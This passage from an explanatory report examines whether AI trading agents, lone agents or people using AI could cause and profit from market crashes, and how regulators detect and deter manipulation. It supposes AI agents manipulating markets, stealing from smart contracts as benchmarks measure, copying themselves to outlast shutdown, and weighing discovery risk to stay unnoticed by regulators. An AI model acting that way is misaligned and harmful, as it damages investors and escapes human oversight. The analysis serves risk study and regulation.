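| Trigger | Trading, a false story or a cyberattack | Its own trades | Anything it can do online |
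| Timing | The person or the AI decides | The system decides within seconds | The agent decides |
| Keeping the profit | The person must be able to spend it | The fund keeps it, and the system needs only the reward | The agent must spend it before anyone freezes it |

### Capital and an account

A trading system inside a large fund has capital and an account from its first day. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes trading agents that would monitor markets and adapt their strategies while pursuing objectives that human managers specify. To mount an attack, such an agent would only have to use the fund's money in a way that its owners did not foresee.

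An agent acting alone has no legal identity, and banks and ordinary brokers have to check their customers' identities. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect such agents to rely on cryptocurrency wallets, because anyone who holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it. A wallet gives an agent access to crypto markets but not to share-index futures or government bonds, where the largest bets are possible.

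Agents already trade with real money in crypto markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which copies of one language model traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. But people had funded all of the accounts, so the study isn't evidence that an agent can get one by itself. An agent could persuade or pay someone to open a brokerage account for it, but that person could keep the money or talk to the police.

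The shortage of capital limits what an attacker can earn from a crash, because the profit depends on the size of its position and not on the total damage. Suppose an agent uses $10,000 as collateral for a $100,000 short position. If the price falls by 1%, the agent makes $1,000, and even a 20% crash would earn it only $20,000. A fund with a $1 billion short position would make $10 million from the 1% fall.

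The agent could steal a larger stake first. But if it stole $10 million, it would already have gained that money without causing a crash, and betting the money on a crash would risk losing it.

### The position, the trigger and the timing

The agent must also keep its $100,000 position open until the trigger comes. If the price rises by 10% first, the agent loses its whole $10,000, and cryptocurrencies often move that much in a week. A large fund can hold a losing position for longer, though its risk managers may order it to close the position.

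Most attackers have neither a trusted outlet for spreading a false story nor enough money to move a major index by trading. A trading system inside a fund usually can't publish anything, so it can only push the price with its own orders or wait for bad news from another source.

An attacker who controls the trigger has a large advantage over an ordinary short seller because it knows when the fall will start, but it still has to guess how far the price will fall and when it will recover. Agents have shown little ability to predict prices in general. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found no sign that the 3,505 accounts could predict the direction of prices. A second group of agents, most of which traded with pretend money, lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents made money in live markets, but one agent's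 return on Tesla shares ranged from a 39% loss to a 22% gain depending on which language model it used. Neither study tested whether an agent can time its exit from a fall that it caused.

### Keeping the money

A person who directs an attack has to be able to spend the profit, so investigators may eventually identify them by tracing the money. An agent acting alone might not need to convert its profit into ordinary money. Qu and colleagues note that some companies already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and that cloud-computing services are starting to accept it too. An agent could therefore spend its profit on computing within hours, long before a regulator had finished its first report. It could still lose the money before spending it if the exchange froze the account or closed the winning position, as some exchanges did in October 2025.

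The profit from a fund's trading system belongs to the fund. If training on profit had taught the system to cause market stress, it would have no use for the money and no reason to hide it. Even if a court later took back all the profit, that would not change what the system had learned unless the developers retrained it.

### Why an AI might want money

An AI could come to want money without being programmed to. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently powerful AI a reason to acquire resources. His example was a chess-playing robot. More computing power would help it play better, so unless its designers were very careful, it would try to break into other machines and steal resources. If the robot learned that money buys computing power, it would have a reason to want money too.

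*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes the argument. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Even an agent that wanted to make only 32 paperclips might acquire resources forever so that it could keep rechecking the count. Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent. An attack on a market is expensive and could lead someone to switch the agent off, so the paperclip example gives little reason to expect one.

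Qu and colleagues describe how an agent could use money to pay for the model it runs on, software tools and rented servers. With a surplus, it could rent more servers and start copies of itself, and the group would survive if new copies appeared faster than people shut down old ones. Until that happens, whoever runs the agent's server can stop it, however much money it has.

An AI agent may need little money to keep itself running. Qu and colleagues cite reports that some systems cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent that could sustain those earnings at that running cost would just about support itself. With $10 million, it could run more than 1,100 copies of itself for a year. An agent would therefore need a windfall only if it had large ambitions or ran on a much more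 expensive model.

### Useful does not mean worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates the claim that money or power would help many agents achieve their goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would be useful to him but says he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

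Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which would require them to have almost no competing values. An AI with much stronger competing values could still manipulate a market. Thorstad admits he is willing to bend his scruples from time to time, and an agent willing to do the same might find it easier to harm thousands of anonymous investors slightly than to rob one bank.

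Thorstad also points out that language models have enough grasp of morality to recognise when an instruction goes too far. When he told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, the model still refused to give people tumours for research. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only a model's stated response to a shocking case. In Margolin's silver experiment, whether a model judged a request to be market manipulation did not predict whether it complied.

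Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals will tend to prefer more of it. But often neither of two options gives more power than the other. A version of Tarsney's example has four possible outcomes:

- Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
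- Option B lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to a half, and the other three have a chance of one sixth each.

An agent that cares only about avoiding shutdown should choose A, which removes that risk, while B leaves it at one in six. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can predict which it will choose.

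A steady income is a bit like option A, and a bet on a crash is like option B. The bet would suit an agent that values a fortune but has no use for a small sum. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any agent. Profits from a crash would give an agent far less power than that.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that even agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, which counts against gambling on a crash. But Gallow's models include nothing that closely resembles gathering resources now to use later, so they are a weak guide to whether an agent would want money at all.

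Developers train real AI systems, so their goals aren't random. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the world alone can't make agents seek power, and that any such tendency depends on how an AI chooses its actions. If so, the best evidence is how actual models behave. They often go too far in pursuing a goal they were given, but there is very little evidence that they gather money for their own purposes. Omohundro and Bostrom give a good reason why an agent might want money, but almost no reason why it would choose to cause a crash to get it.

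### Other ways to get money

Work is the least risky source of income, and agents are getting better at it quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a client would pay for. The best agent completed 2.5% when the test first appeared in 2025. An agent working alone would still need a client and a way to be paid.

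AI-assisted fraud already brings in large sums. The FBI attributed $893 million of reported losses to schemes that used AI and said the true figure was almost certainly higher (Atlantic Council, *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*). In November 2026, India's computer-security agency warned that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). These cases are evidence about human misuse, because people were using AI as a tool.

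Researchers have measured theft most precisely. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. If its code has a flaw, a thief can sometimes take the money. Researchers can copy a blockchain into a simulator, let an AI agent attack a contract there and measure how much money it steals.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test from 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together broke into 207 of them and took a simulated $550 million. Some of those thefts might have been in the models' training data. In a fairer test, using only contracts robbed after that data was collected, the three best models took up to $4.6 million.

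By May 2026 the sums were much larger. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 thefts from that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 and took $35 million. The amount Anthropic's best model could take had been doubling about every three weeks. At that rate, it would reach about $5 trillion in another year, far more than all smart contracts hold, so the growth has to slow. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a separate test with 200 cases, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million. The much cheaper DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million for about 37 cents a case, or roughly $74 in total.

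These figures overstate what an agent could earn, because every contract in the tests had a flaw that a real thief had already found. When Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, it found two it could steal from. It took $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run, leaving a profit of $218. Four days later, a real thief exploited one of the two flaws and got about $1,000. In the researchers' main test, each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices, so the results don't show what an agent with no starting money could steal.

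Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5 did, and even modest thefts are an attractive alternative to profiting from a crash. To make $35 million from a 1% fall in a share index, an attacker would need a $3.5 billion short position. If the exchange required collateral worth 5% of the position, the attacker would have to post $175 million.

An attacker can crash a token's price and gain little from the crash. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that one attacker stole tokens and also created new ones without permission. Most of the profit came from the stolen tokens. The new tokens earned very little and crashed the price, which reduced the value of what the attacker was selling.

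Theft and manipulation can also overlap. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* (White) describes a thief who forged a price report so that a small amount of collateral appeared to be worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it and kept the loan. Only one piece of software had to accept the false price, so the thief didn't need to move any market.

| Source of money | Capital needed | Who is likely to notice | Can anyone take the money back? |
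|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | Almost none | The client | No reason to |
| Honest trading | The whole stake | The broker or exchange | No reason to |
| Fraud | Little | The victim, sometimes within hours | Sometimes, if a bank acts quickly |
| Theft from smart contracts | Often little | Anyone who watches the blockchain | Rarely |
| Causing market stress | A great deal | Regulators, exchanges and the press | Often, if the profit is in a regulated account |

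*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that losses from flawed smart contracts are often instant and irreversible, unlike the harm from many other software bugs. But victims can sometimes respond, as Hydration did when it paused its network and offered the thief 10% of the money to return the rest.

Theft therefore looks better than causing a crash in almost every respect for an agent that acts alone and is willing to break the law. But a trading system that can only buy and sell can't steal from a smart contract or write blog posts, so if honest trading earns less than causing stress, stress may be its best option. A person directing an AI may also prefer manipulation to theft if they already have a brokerage account and understand markets, partly because manipulation can pass for ordinary trading.

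### An agent that wants to stay unnoticed

After a crash, regulators, exchanges and journalists want to know who profited. An agent that aims to operate for years has good reason to avoid their attention.

Let G be the expected profit from an attack, p the extra chance that somebody discovers the agent because of it, and V what the agent expects to earn by carrying on quietly. The attack is worthwhile only if

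G > p × V.

Suppose an agent makes $200 a week after its costs and expects to continue for five years, so it stands to lose about $52,000 if it is discovered. An attack that earns $1,000 makes sense only if it raises the chance of discovery by less than about 2 percentage points. This calculation doesn't estimate how likely regulators are to catch a manipulator, but an agent whose scheme needs a large public event could rarely count on a risk that low.

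A crisis could also damage things the agent depends on. If crypto prices collapse, the money in its wallet may lose much of its value. If a bank run stops payments, the company it rents servers from may fail.

This reasoning fails when V is small. An agent with orders to make as much money as possible by Friday may have nothing to protect after Friday. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next week is in the same position. An agent that has already made a hundred copies of itself might accept losing one if investigators couldn't use that copy to find the others.

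It also fails if the agent never considers discovery. A program that a fund has trained only on profit ignores p, so it would lack the restraint that might protect the public from a cautious schemer. If a person misuses an AI, that person decides how much risk to take and may wrongly believe that investigators will blame the AI.

Finally, p is much lower when a market is already under stress, because a short seller who sells a little more after bad news is hard to tell from ordinary traders. An agent that does this can deepen and profit from a crisis that it may not have caused. Of all the ways to profit from stress, this is probably the best suited to an agent that wants to stay hidden. It is also the closest to how Hall's imaginary trader, Flo, behaves.

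### States that want the damage

A hostile government may want to cause harm rather than make a profit, so it doesn't need a short position and can accept a loss. In the earlier example of a large share index, causing a half-percent fall cost the seller up to about $840 million. Many governments could afford that, but it is a lot of money for a fall that might reverse the same day. A false report or a cyberattack during a period of stress would cost far less. Investigators would also lack one of their best clues if there were no short position to find.

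Governments have other reasons to hold back. The victim might retaliate. Many governments also own foreign bonds and depend on foreign trade, so a crash abroad would hurt them too, though a heavily sanctioned country has less to lose.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that AI agents would make such attacks much easier. Its article describes campaigns in which a state uses AI to corrupt the data that trading models rely on, spread false stories and create fake identities that get past banks' checks. Agents could do this very quickly, adapt to the defenders' response and make it harder to tell who was responsible. In one scenario, attackers hit regional American banks with ransomware and short the banks' shares to profit from the panic.

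Some of this is plausible. Fake identities would help with the account requirement, which is the hardest one for software to meet without people. But the evidence is thin. The article's most important example is from March 2025, when several Western financial institutions supposedly detected trading that suggested somebody had tampered with their models' data. The details are reportedly confidential, so outsiders can't check whether an attack took place, who was behind it or whether AI was involved. The ransomware scenario and the later satellite attacks are hypothetical.

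The figures in the article concern theft and extortion, not attacks on markets. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and Russian-linked ransomware groups such as Conti have extorted hundreds of millions of dollars from Western companies. If anything, North Korea's record suggests that a state that needs money would rather steal it than crash a market. Much like an AI agent acting alone, North Korea can't easily open an account with a Western broker, and it too has turned to crypto.

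The Atlantic Council article also blurs the difference between wanting money and wanting damage. It suggests that North Korea could use disinformation to make its sales of stolen assets move the market as much as possible. But a thief who wants money should try to move the market as little as possible, because a bigger fall lowers the price of the stolen assets, unless the thief has also bet on the fall. The article also says that states could use attacks that are hard to trace to coerce their opponents, but a government can't give in to a threat if it doesn't know who is making it or what they want.

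A state that only wants to weaken a rival has no such problem. It could wait until a bank was already in trouble and then spread false stories about it, which Bulgaria's security agency accused a local group of doing in 2014. AI would make it cheaper to produce these stories in large numbers and in any language. The state also wouldn't need to close a short position before the bank's shares recovered.

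## Detecting manipulation and proving it

Regulated brokers keep records of their clients' bets that prices will fall, so investigators can usually find out who gained from a crash. It is harder to establish whether one of those people caused the crash, and harder still to convince a court that they did so deliberately.

### What surveillance records

Exchanges use software that scans orders for known patterns, such as large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels, the same owner on both sides of a trade, or a burst of buying in the minutes that set the closing price. An analyst reviews each alert and may ask the broker for an explanation. Brokers run similar checks on their own customers.

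| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange's alerts | Every order on that exchange, including cancelled ones | Trading elsewhere, and often the customer behind the broker |
| Broker's alerts | A customer's identity, orders and positions at that broker | The customer's accounts at other brokers |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders and trades in shares and options across US markets | Futures, crypto, foreign markets and customers' names |
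| European suspicious-transaction reports | Orders and trades that a firm or exchange found suspicious | Anything the firm or exchange did not recognise |
| Searches after a shock | Accounts that held positions that gained | Whether the owner caused the shock or was lucky |

When a trader pushes a price in one market and profits in another, the trades may look ordinary in each. India's regulator could compare Jane Street's share trades with its options trades because it oversees both markets. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the options on them, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most futures.

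The Consolidated Audit Trail was meant to remove some of these gaps. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the "flash crash" in US share prices. Until then, investigators had to piece together records from different sources, which was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The exchanges reported that the trail was fully working only in July 2024. It is now the only source that shows US regulators individual orders across markets, but XBRL International's *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) says it covers shares and options. It does not cover stock-index futures, where the flash crash began.

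The trail also no longer contains customers' names, because the SEC let the exchanges remove names, addresses and other personal details to protect privacy. Regulators therefore still rely on older systems, including electronic "blue sheets" that brokers fill in on request. The SEC expected the trail to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The company that runs the trail asked for permission to delete data more than three years old, according to the law firm Katten. Three years is short for this kind of work, as US prosecutors took five to charge anyone over the flash crash. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) accepted a modified set of cost cuts in March, and in April the agency asked whether to replace the trail altogether, Katten reports.

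European law relies more on firms' judgment. Exchanges and brokers must tell their national regulator without delay about any order or trade they reasonably suspect is abusive, including orders that never traded. Investment firms must also report every trade and identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. This would help an investigator trace a trade to a firm's agent. But each firm assigns its own codes, so fifty funds using agents built on the same model would report them under fifty unrelated codes.

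When trading crosses borders, regulators have to ask each other for records. More than 120 regulators have signed an agreement to share them, but requests take time, and some crypto exchanges have no regulator that can respond.

After a shock, investigators can work backwards from the accounts that gained. US authorities did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because someone had bought an unusual number of options that would pay off if airline shares fell. The official commission on the attacks found that an innocent buyer, a single American investment institution with no conceivable link to al-Qaeda, had bought 95% of the suspicious options on United Airlines' parent company on 6 September. Its trading strategy also included buying shares in American Airlines.

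Such searches work best when few people had a reason to make the bet. After the UK's mini-budget in 2022, every hedge fund that had bet against government bonds stood to gain, and nobody suggested that the funds had caused the fall in bond prices.

### How much manipulation goes unpunished

*Stock Market Manipulations* (2006), by Rajesh Aggarwal and Guojun Wu, covers 142 manipulation cases that the SEC announced between January 1990 and October 2001. The manipulators tried to raise the price in 120 of them and to lower it in only one. Nearly half the cases involved shares that traded outside the main exchanges, and the manipulators were often company insiders, brokers or large shareholders.

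Only one of the 142 cases involved pushing a share price down, which suggests that such attacks are rare. Pushing a price up is also easier for most people, since they don't have to borrow shares. But the sample includes only manipulators whom the SEC caught, and a deliberately caused fall may be harder to distinguish from one caused by ordinary bad news. The cases also predate most algorithmic trading.

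*Stock Price Manipulation: Prevalence and Determinants* (2014), by Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš, estimated how often people trade late in the day to shift a share's closing price, including cases that were never prosecuted. Using data on prosecuted cases from US and Canadian exchanges, they jointly estimated the probability that someone manipulated a given share on a given day and the probability that the authorities prosecuted if so. They concluded that about 1% of closing prices were manipulated and that roughly 300 instances went unprosecuted for each one prosecuted.

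That ratio depends heavily on the model. The data show only the cases that were both manipulated and prosecuted, so a low number could mean little manipulation or poor detection. To separate the two, the researchers had to assume that some factors affect only the chance of manipulation or only the chance of detection. The ratio is also a poor guide to crashes, because moving a closing price by a fraction of a percent at the end of a month, perhaps to flatter a fund's results, attracts much less attention than a market-wide fall.

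If each instance of manipulation independently carried a 1-in-300 chance of prosecution, someone who manipulated the market 100 times would face about a 28% chance of being prosecuted at least once.

Alerts are also less useful when manipulation is rare. Suppose an alert catches 90% of manipulated closing prices and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1% of closing prices are manipulated, 10,000 of them produce 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, few enough for an analyst to check. If only one in 10,000 is part of an attempt to start a crash, the same alert produces about 110 false alerts for every correct one.

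### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close, with much of the fall coming within minutes. It recovered about two thirds of the loss by the end of the day. That September, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report that focused on a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already short of buyers.

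The report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors announced spoofing charges against him. They accused him of using a program that kept large sell orders visible but moved them away before anyone could accept them. On the day of the crash, those orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

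The delay happened despite warnings. According to the criminal complaint, the futures exchange had already questioned Sarao about his orders by the day of the crash. The exchange also held records of every order. But nobody connected his orders with the crash until another trader studied the recorded data and reported the pattern to the CFTC.

The authorities said that Sarao contributed to the crash, but there are good reasons to doubt that he caused it. He had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, and on 6 May he switched the program off several minutes before prices reached their low. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) examined the order records and found it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause, giving more weight to market conditions and the large automated sale. His orders could still have made the market more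 fragile, since other programs may have sold or withdrawn in response to so many apparent sellers.

No court had to settle this, because Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. A trader commits spoofing by placing an order intending to cancel it, whether or not the order moves the price. In January 2020, after Sarao had helped the authorities with other cases, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

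### What prices alone can reveal

Since account records take time to collect, a regulator might hope to spot a dangerous market from its prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, worked out which statistics could help. The model describes an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula, as on many crypto exchanges. In each period,

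return = β × direction of the last move + news,

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If β is positive, traders who follow the last move dominate, which is herding. If it is negative, most trade against the last move, which Aldridge calls arbitrage.

Suppose β is 1% in a market with herding and −1% in a market with arbitrage, and news typically moves the price by 1% in both. After a fall, herding lowers the next return by 1% and arbitrage raises it by 1%. After a rise, the effects are reversed. Rises and falls are equally common, so over time herding and arbitrage each add 1% to half of the returns in their market and subtract 1% from the other half. The two markets have the same volatility, the same risk of a large loss in any one period and, with equal numbers of traders, the same turnover. But a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and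 1.2 in the arbitrage market.

A regulator who tracked only volatility, turnover or the frequency of large losses therefore couldn't tell a market that amplifies shocks from one that dampens them. The regulator could tell them apart by looking at the order of the returns. In this example, a price move goes in the same direction as the previous one 84% of the time under herding and 16% of the time under arbitrage.

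Weaker feedback takes longer to detect. If s is the typical size of news and δ is the acceptable chance of error, counting repeated directions is reliable after

9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ) observations.

With feedback a tenth as strong as the news and a 5% chance of error, that comes to about 2,700 observations, or nearly four months of hourly prices. Aldridge proved that no method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than about 80 observations. If the feedback were ten times weaker, both numbers would be a hundred times larger.

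These results assume that news is equally likely to be good or bad, that its typical size never changes, and that each piece of news is independent of the last. They also assume that traders react only to the direction of the latest move and that β stays constant. Real markets have calm and turbulent periods, so large falls can cluster without any herding.

Aldridge compared the model with nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. One measure of feedback, the two-hour variance ratio, should be above 1 if herding dominates. It was between 1.010 and 1.017, too close to 1 to indicate herding. Yet the data included the wave of forced sales on 10 October 2025, when one of the three coins lost over a quarter of its value in an hour. Forced sales lasting a few hours can easily go unnoticed in a statistic averaged over 17,000 hours. Aldridge recommends looking at how feedback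 varies over time and allowing for changes in volatility. This is sensible but requires enough data from each period.

Even clear evidence of positive feedback would not show who caused it, because funds that sell together by accident can produce the same β as traders who sell together for profit. In another part of the model, profit-seeking programs could trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. They never gained by trading against it. When 15% of them started out trading with the herd, almost all learned to stay out, but when 40% did, 98% ended up trading with it. Runs of falls then lasted 3.6 periods on average, up from 2.6 with the herd alone. Programs that have been harmless so far may therefore not remain so when more of them start to follow trends, and their past behavior is only weak evidence that they will.

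A firm's own loss records can also mislead it. In the model, a herd-following firm sells half its maximum holding after each fall, so its own losses last at most two periods even though its selling prolongs the market's fall.

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* that surveillance could give priority to abnormal turnover and rapid order cycling if further tests support their early results. They trained a "manipulator" program on the same cryptocurrencies and found that its spells of stress were few but long. This is little evidence about how real manipulators trade, because they rewarded the program for trading often, its trades did not affect prices, and they relied on one training run per set-up. The schemes that use a linked market depend on position size, which turnover doesn't measure.

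Combining records from many firms would help more. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own AI agents on anonymised data from many institutions to find collusive or destabilising patterns. Each firm would also attach programs to its trading models to enforce limits within milliseconds. The regulators' agents might detect a pattern that no single firm could see, but someone would still have to identify the accounts behind it, and criminals would not share their data voluntarily.

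### Proving intent

Most US law on manipulation depends on the trader's state of mind. One provision bans trading that moves a share price if the trader's purpose is to get others to buy or sell. In a traditional futures case, the CFTC must show that the trader was able to influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused and intended the artificial price. Under a 2010 reform, it can also bring fraud-based manipulation cases, in which proving recklessness is enough.

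The CFTC's 2018 loss to DRW, a Chicago trading firm, shows that a manipulation case can depend on what the trader believed. DRW had bid for thinly traded interest-rate futures near the time when the exchange set their daily value. Its bids raised that value and the firm's profits. But the judge accepted that DRW thought the contracts were worth more than it was bidding, and anyone could have sold to it at those prices. The same bids could have been manipulation if they had come from a trader who thought the price was already too high.

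Intent is easiest to prove when a person misuses an AI. A written instruction to drive down a company's shares would be excellent evidence, and the AI's records might preserve it. However, if a firm rewards a trading agent for profit and the agent learns to cause market stress, there may be no such instruction. US law doesn't treat software as a person who can form intent, so a prosecutor would have to show what the firm's staff intended or knew.

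Many language models write down their reasoning, which gives investigators evidence that Q-learning programs do not. If a firm's staff had read a plan to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, like the one in the silver-trading experiment, and left the agent running, it would be much easier to argue that they were reckless. A careless firm therefore has a reason not to keep or read these notes, unless the rules require it to.

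The EU's Market Abuse Regulation reaches further, covering trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. Regulators don't have to prove that the trader intended this. Traders have a defence if they had a legitimate reason for the trade and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The UK kept much the same rules after leaving the EU. Criminal charges generally still require intent or knowledge, so a firm whose agent learned to manipulate prices might pay a large fine without anyone going to prison. Regulators can also punish poor controls without alleging manipulation, as the UK did with Citigroup after 2004.

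### Mango Markets

There was little dispute about who made the Mango Markets trades. Mango was a cryptocurrency exchange, run largely by software, that let customers borrow against the value of their positions. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts there to sell himself futures-like contracts on about 480 million of Mango's own tokens, at roughly 4 cents each. He then bought the token on other exchanges, whose prices Mango used to value the contracts. The token was thinly traded, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour.

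Every 10-cent rise added about $48 million to the buying account's paper gain. Eisenberg used that gain as collateral to borrow about $110 million of cryptocurrency and withdrew it. Finding someone to take the other side of a large bet is usually a problem, but he used his second account to take it. That account could not pay its losses, so Mango's other customers bore them.

Within days Eisenberg publicly acknowledged the trades and called them legal. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with holders of Mango's tokens. US prosecutors disagreed that the trades were legal, and in April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

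On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set the verdict aside. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown a sufficient link between the trading and New York, where they tried the case. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) notes that courts rarely overturn a jury's verdict, especially over where a trial took place. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement. Mango's software had measured the collateral itself, and Mango had no terms of service requiring customers to repay loans.

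This did not establish that anything a program allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that what Mango's code permitted was relevant to conduct on Mango itself, but the court judged the token purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors can usually retry a case that failed because the trial was in the wrong place.

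Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide set out borrowers' obligations, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also pointed out that people could change or pause Mango's code, and compared it to the software banks use to approve loans. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

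The appeal matters beyond crypto because AI agents and other programs increasingly accept prices and collateral without a person checking them. If misleading a program in this way is not fraud, prosecutors would have to rely more on manipulation law, which has its own problems of proof. Their recent record with fraud charges is mixed. In another case WilmerHale discusses, a federal appeals court in 2025 voided currency trader Mark Johnson's conviction over trading ahead of a client's large order.

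### Liability without proof of intent

In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), the law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that a law that depends on intent is a weak deterrent when algorithms choose the trades, because an algorithm can't legally form an intent and its developers' intentions are hard to establish. One alternative is to make a firm responsible for the harm its algorithm does to a market. Another is to treat an AI's actions as those of whoever deployed it. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill introduced in December 2023 that did not become law, would have taken the second approach, with an exception for people who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

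The main objection to a rule based only on effects is that all large trades move prices. The forced sellers in the 2022 gilt crisis did much more damage than most manipulators. If such sellers risked a penalty, some might sell earlier or avoid the market, and dealers might offer to trade smaller amounts. Another law professor, Yesha Yadav, warned in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could impose excessive costs because small errors are unavoidable in algorithmic trading.

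Allowing a defence for legitimate trades avoids much of this problem, but firms that trade with AI may struggle to use it. A pension fund can show that it sold to meet a margin call, while a firm may have no comparable explanation for a trade that its program chose after millions of rounds of training. This could be useful if it discouraged firms from using programs they can't explain, though it would also discourage some harmless ones.

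Effects can be as hard to prove as intent. Researchers still disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the flash crash, and Jane Street disputes that its trades moved Indian share prices as the regulator claims. A rule against trades that are "likely" to mislead, as in Europe, makes the regulator's task easier, but the two sides can still argue about effects. Under the reasonable-steps approach, investigators instead check whether the firm tested its agent, limited its positions and kept its records. They can do this without working out how prices would have moved if the agent had never traded.

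Making manipulation easier to prove would not help in cases that nobody detects. If the authorities caught one manipulated price in 300 and only took back the profit, a manipulator would expect to lose a third of a percent of what they made. To make the scheme unprofitable on average, a fine would have to be about 300 times the profit, which is more than many firms could pay. Detection is probably more likely when manipulation causes a crash, but finding more cases would still deter manipulators more than making known cases easier to win.

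An agent that acts alone has no owner to fine. The authorities could pursue whoever released it, if they can find that person, or order exchanges to freeze its money and hosting companies to shut down its servers.

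## Limiting the damage

Fines and prosecutions come long after a crash, and an AI agent without an owner may never face either. Other defences don't require proving anything about the attacker. They limit how much anyone can bet before a crash, interrupt the selling once it starts, or reduce what the attacker gains from it.

### Limits on positions and borrowing

A manipulator who pushes a price in one market to profit in another needs a derivative position much larger than the trades that move the price, and a position limit caps the size of that position. Since October 2025, India's regulator, SEBI, has generally capped a trader's intraday net position in index options at ₹50 billion. By SEBI's account, Jane Street's options bet in January 2024 was 7.3 times its purchases of ₹43.7 billion. To keep that ratio under the new cap, a trader could buy only about ₹7 billion. By the square-root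 law of price impact, this would move the index about 40% as far. The bet would also be less than a sixth of the size, so the profit would be about 6% of the original.

The cap applies to each trader separately, so ten firms, or ten programs that had learned to act together, could each stay below it while exceeding it in total. A trader can also bet through private contracts with a bank or on a foreign market, where the exchange may not see the position. The cap also can't be very low, because large investors use the same options to protect themselves against a fall.

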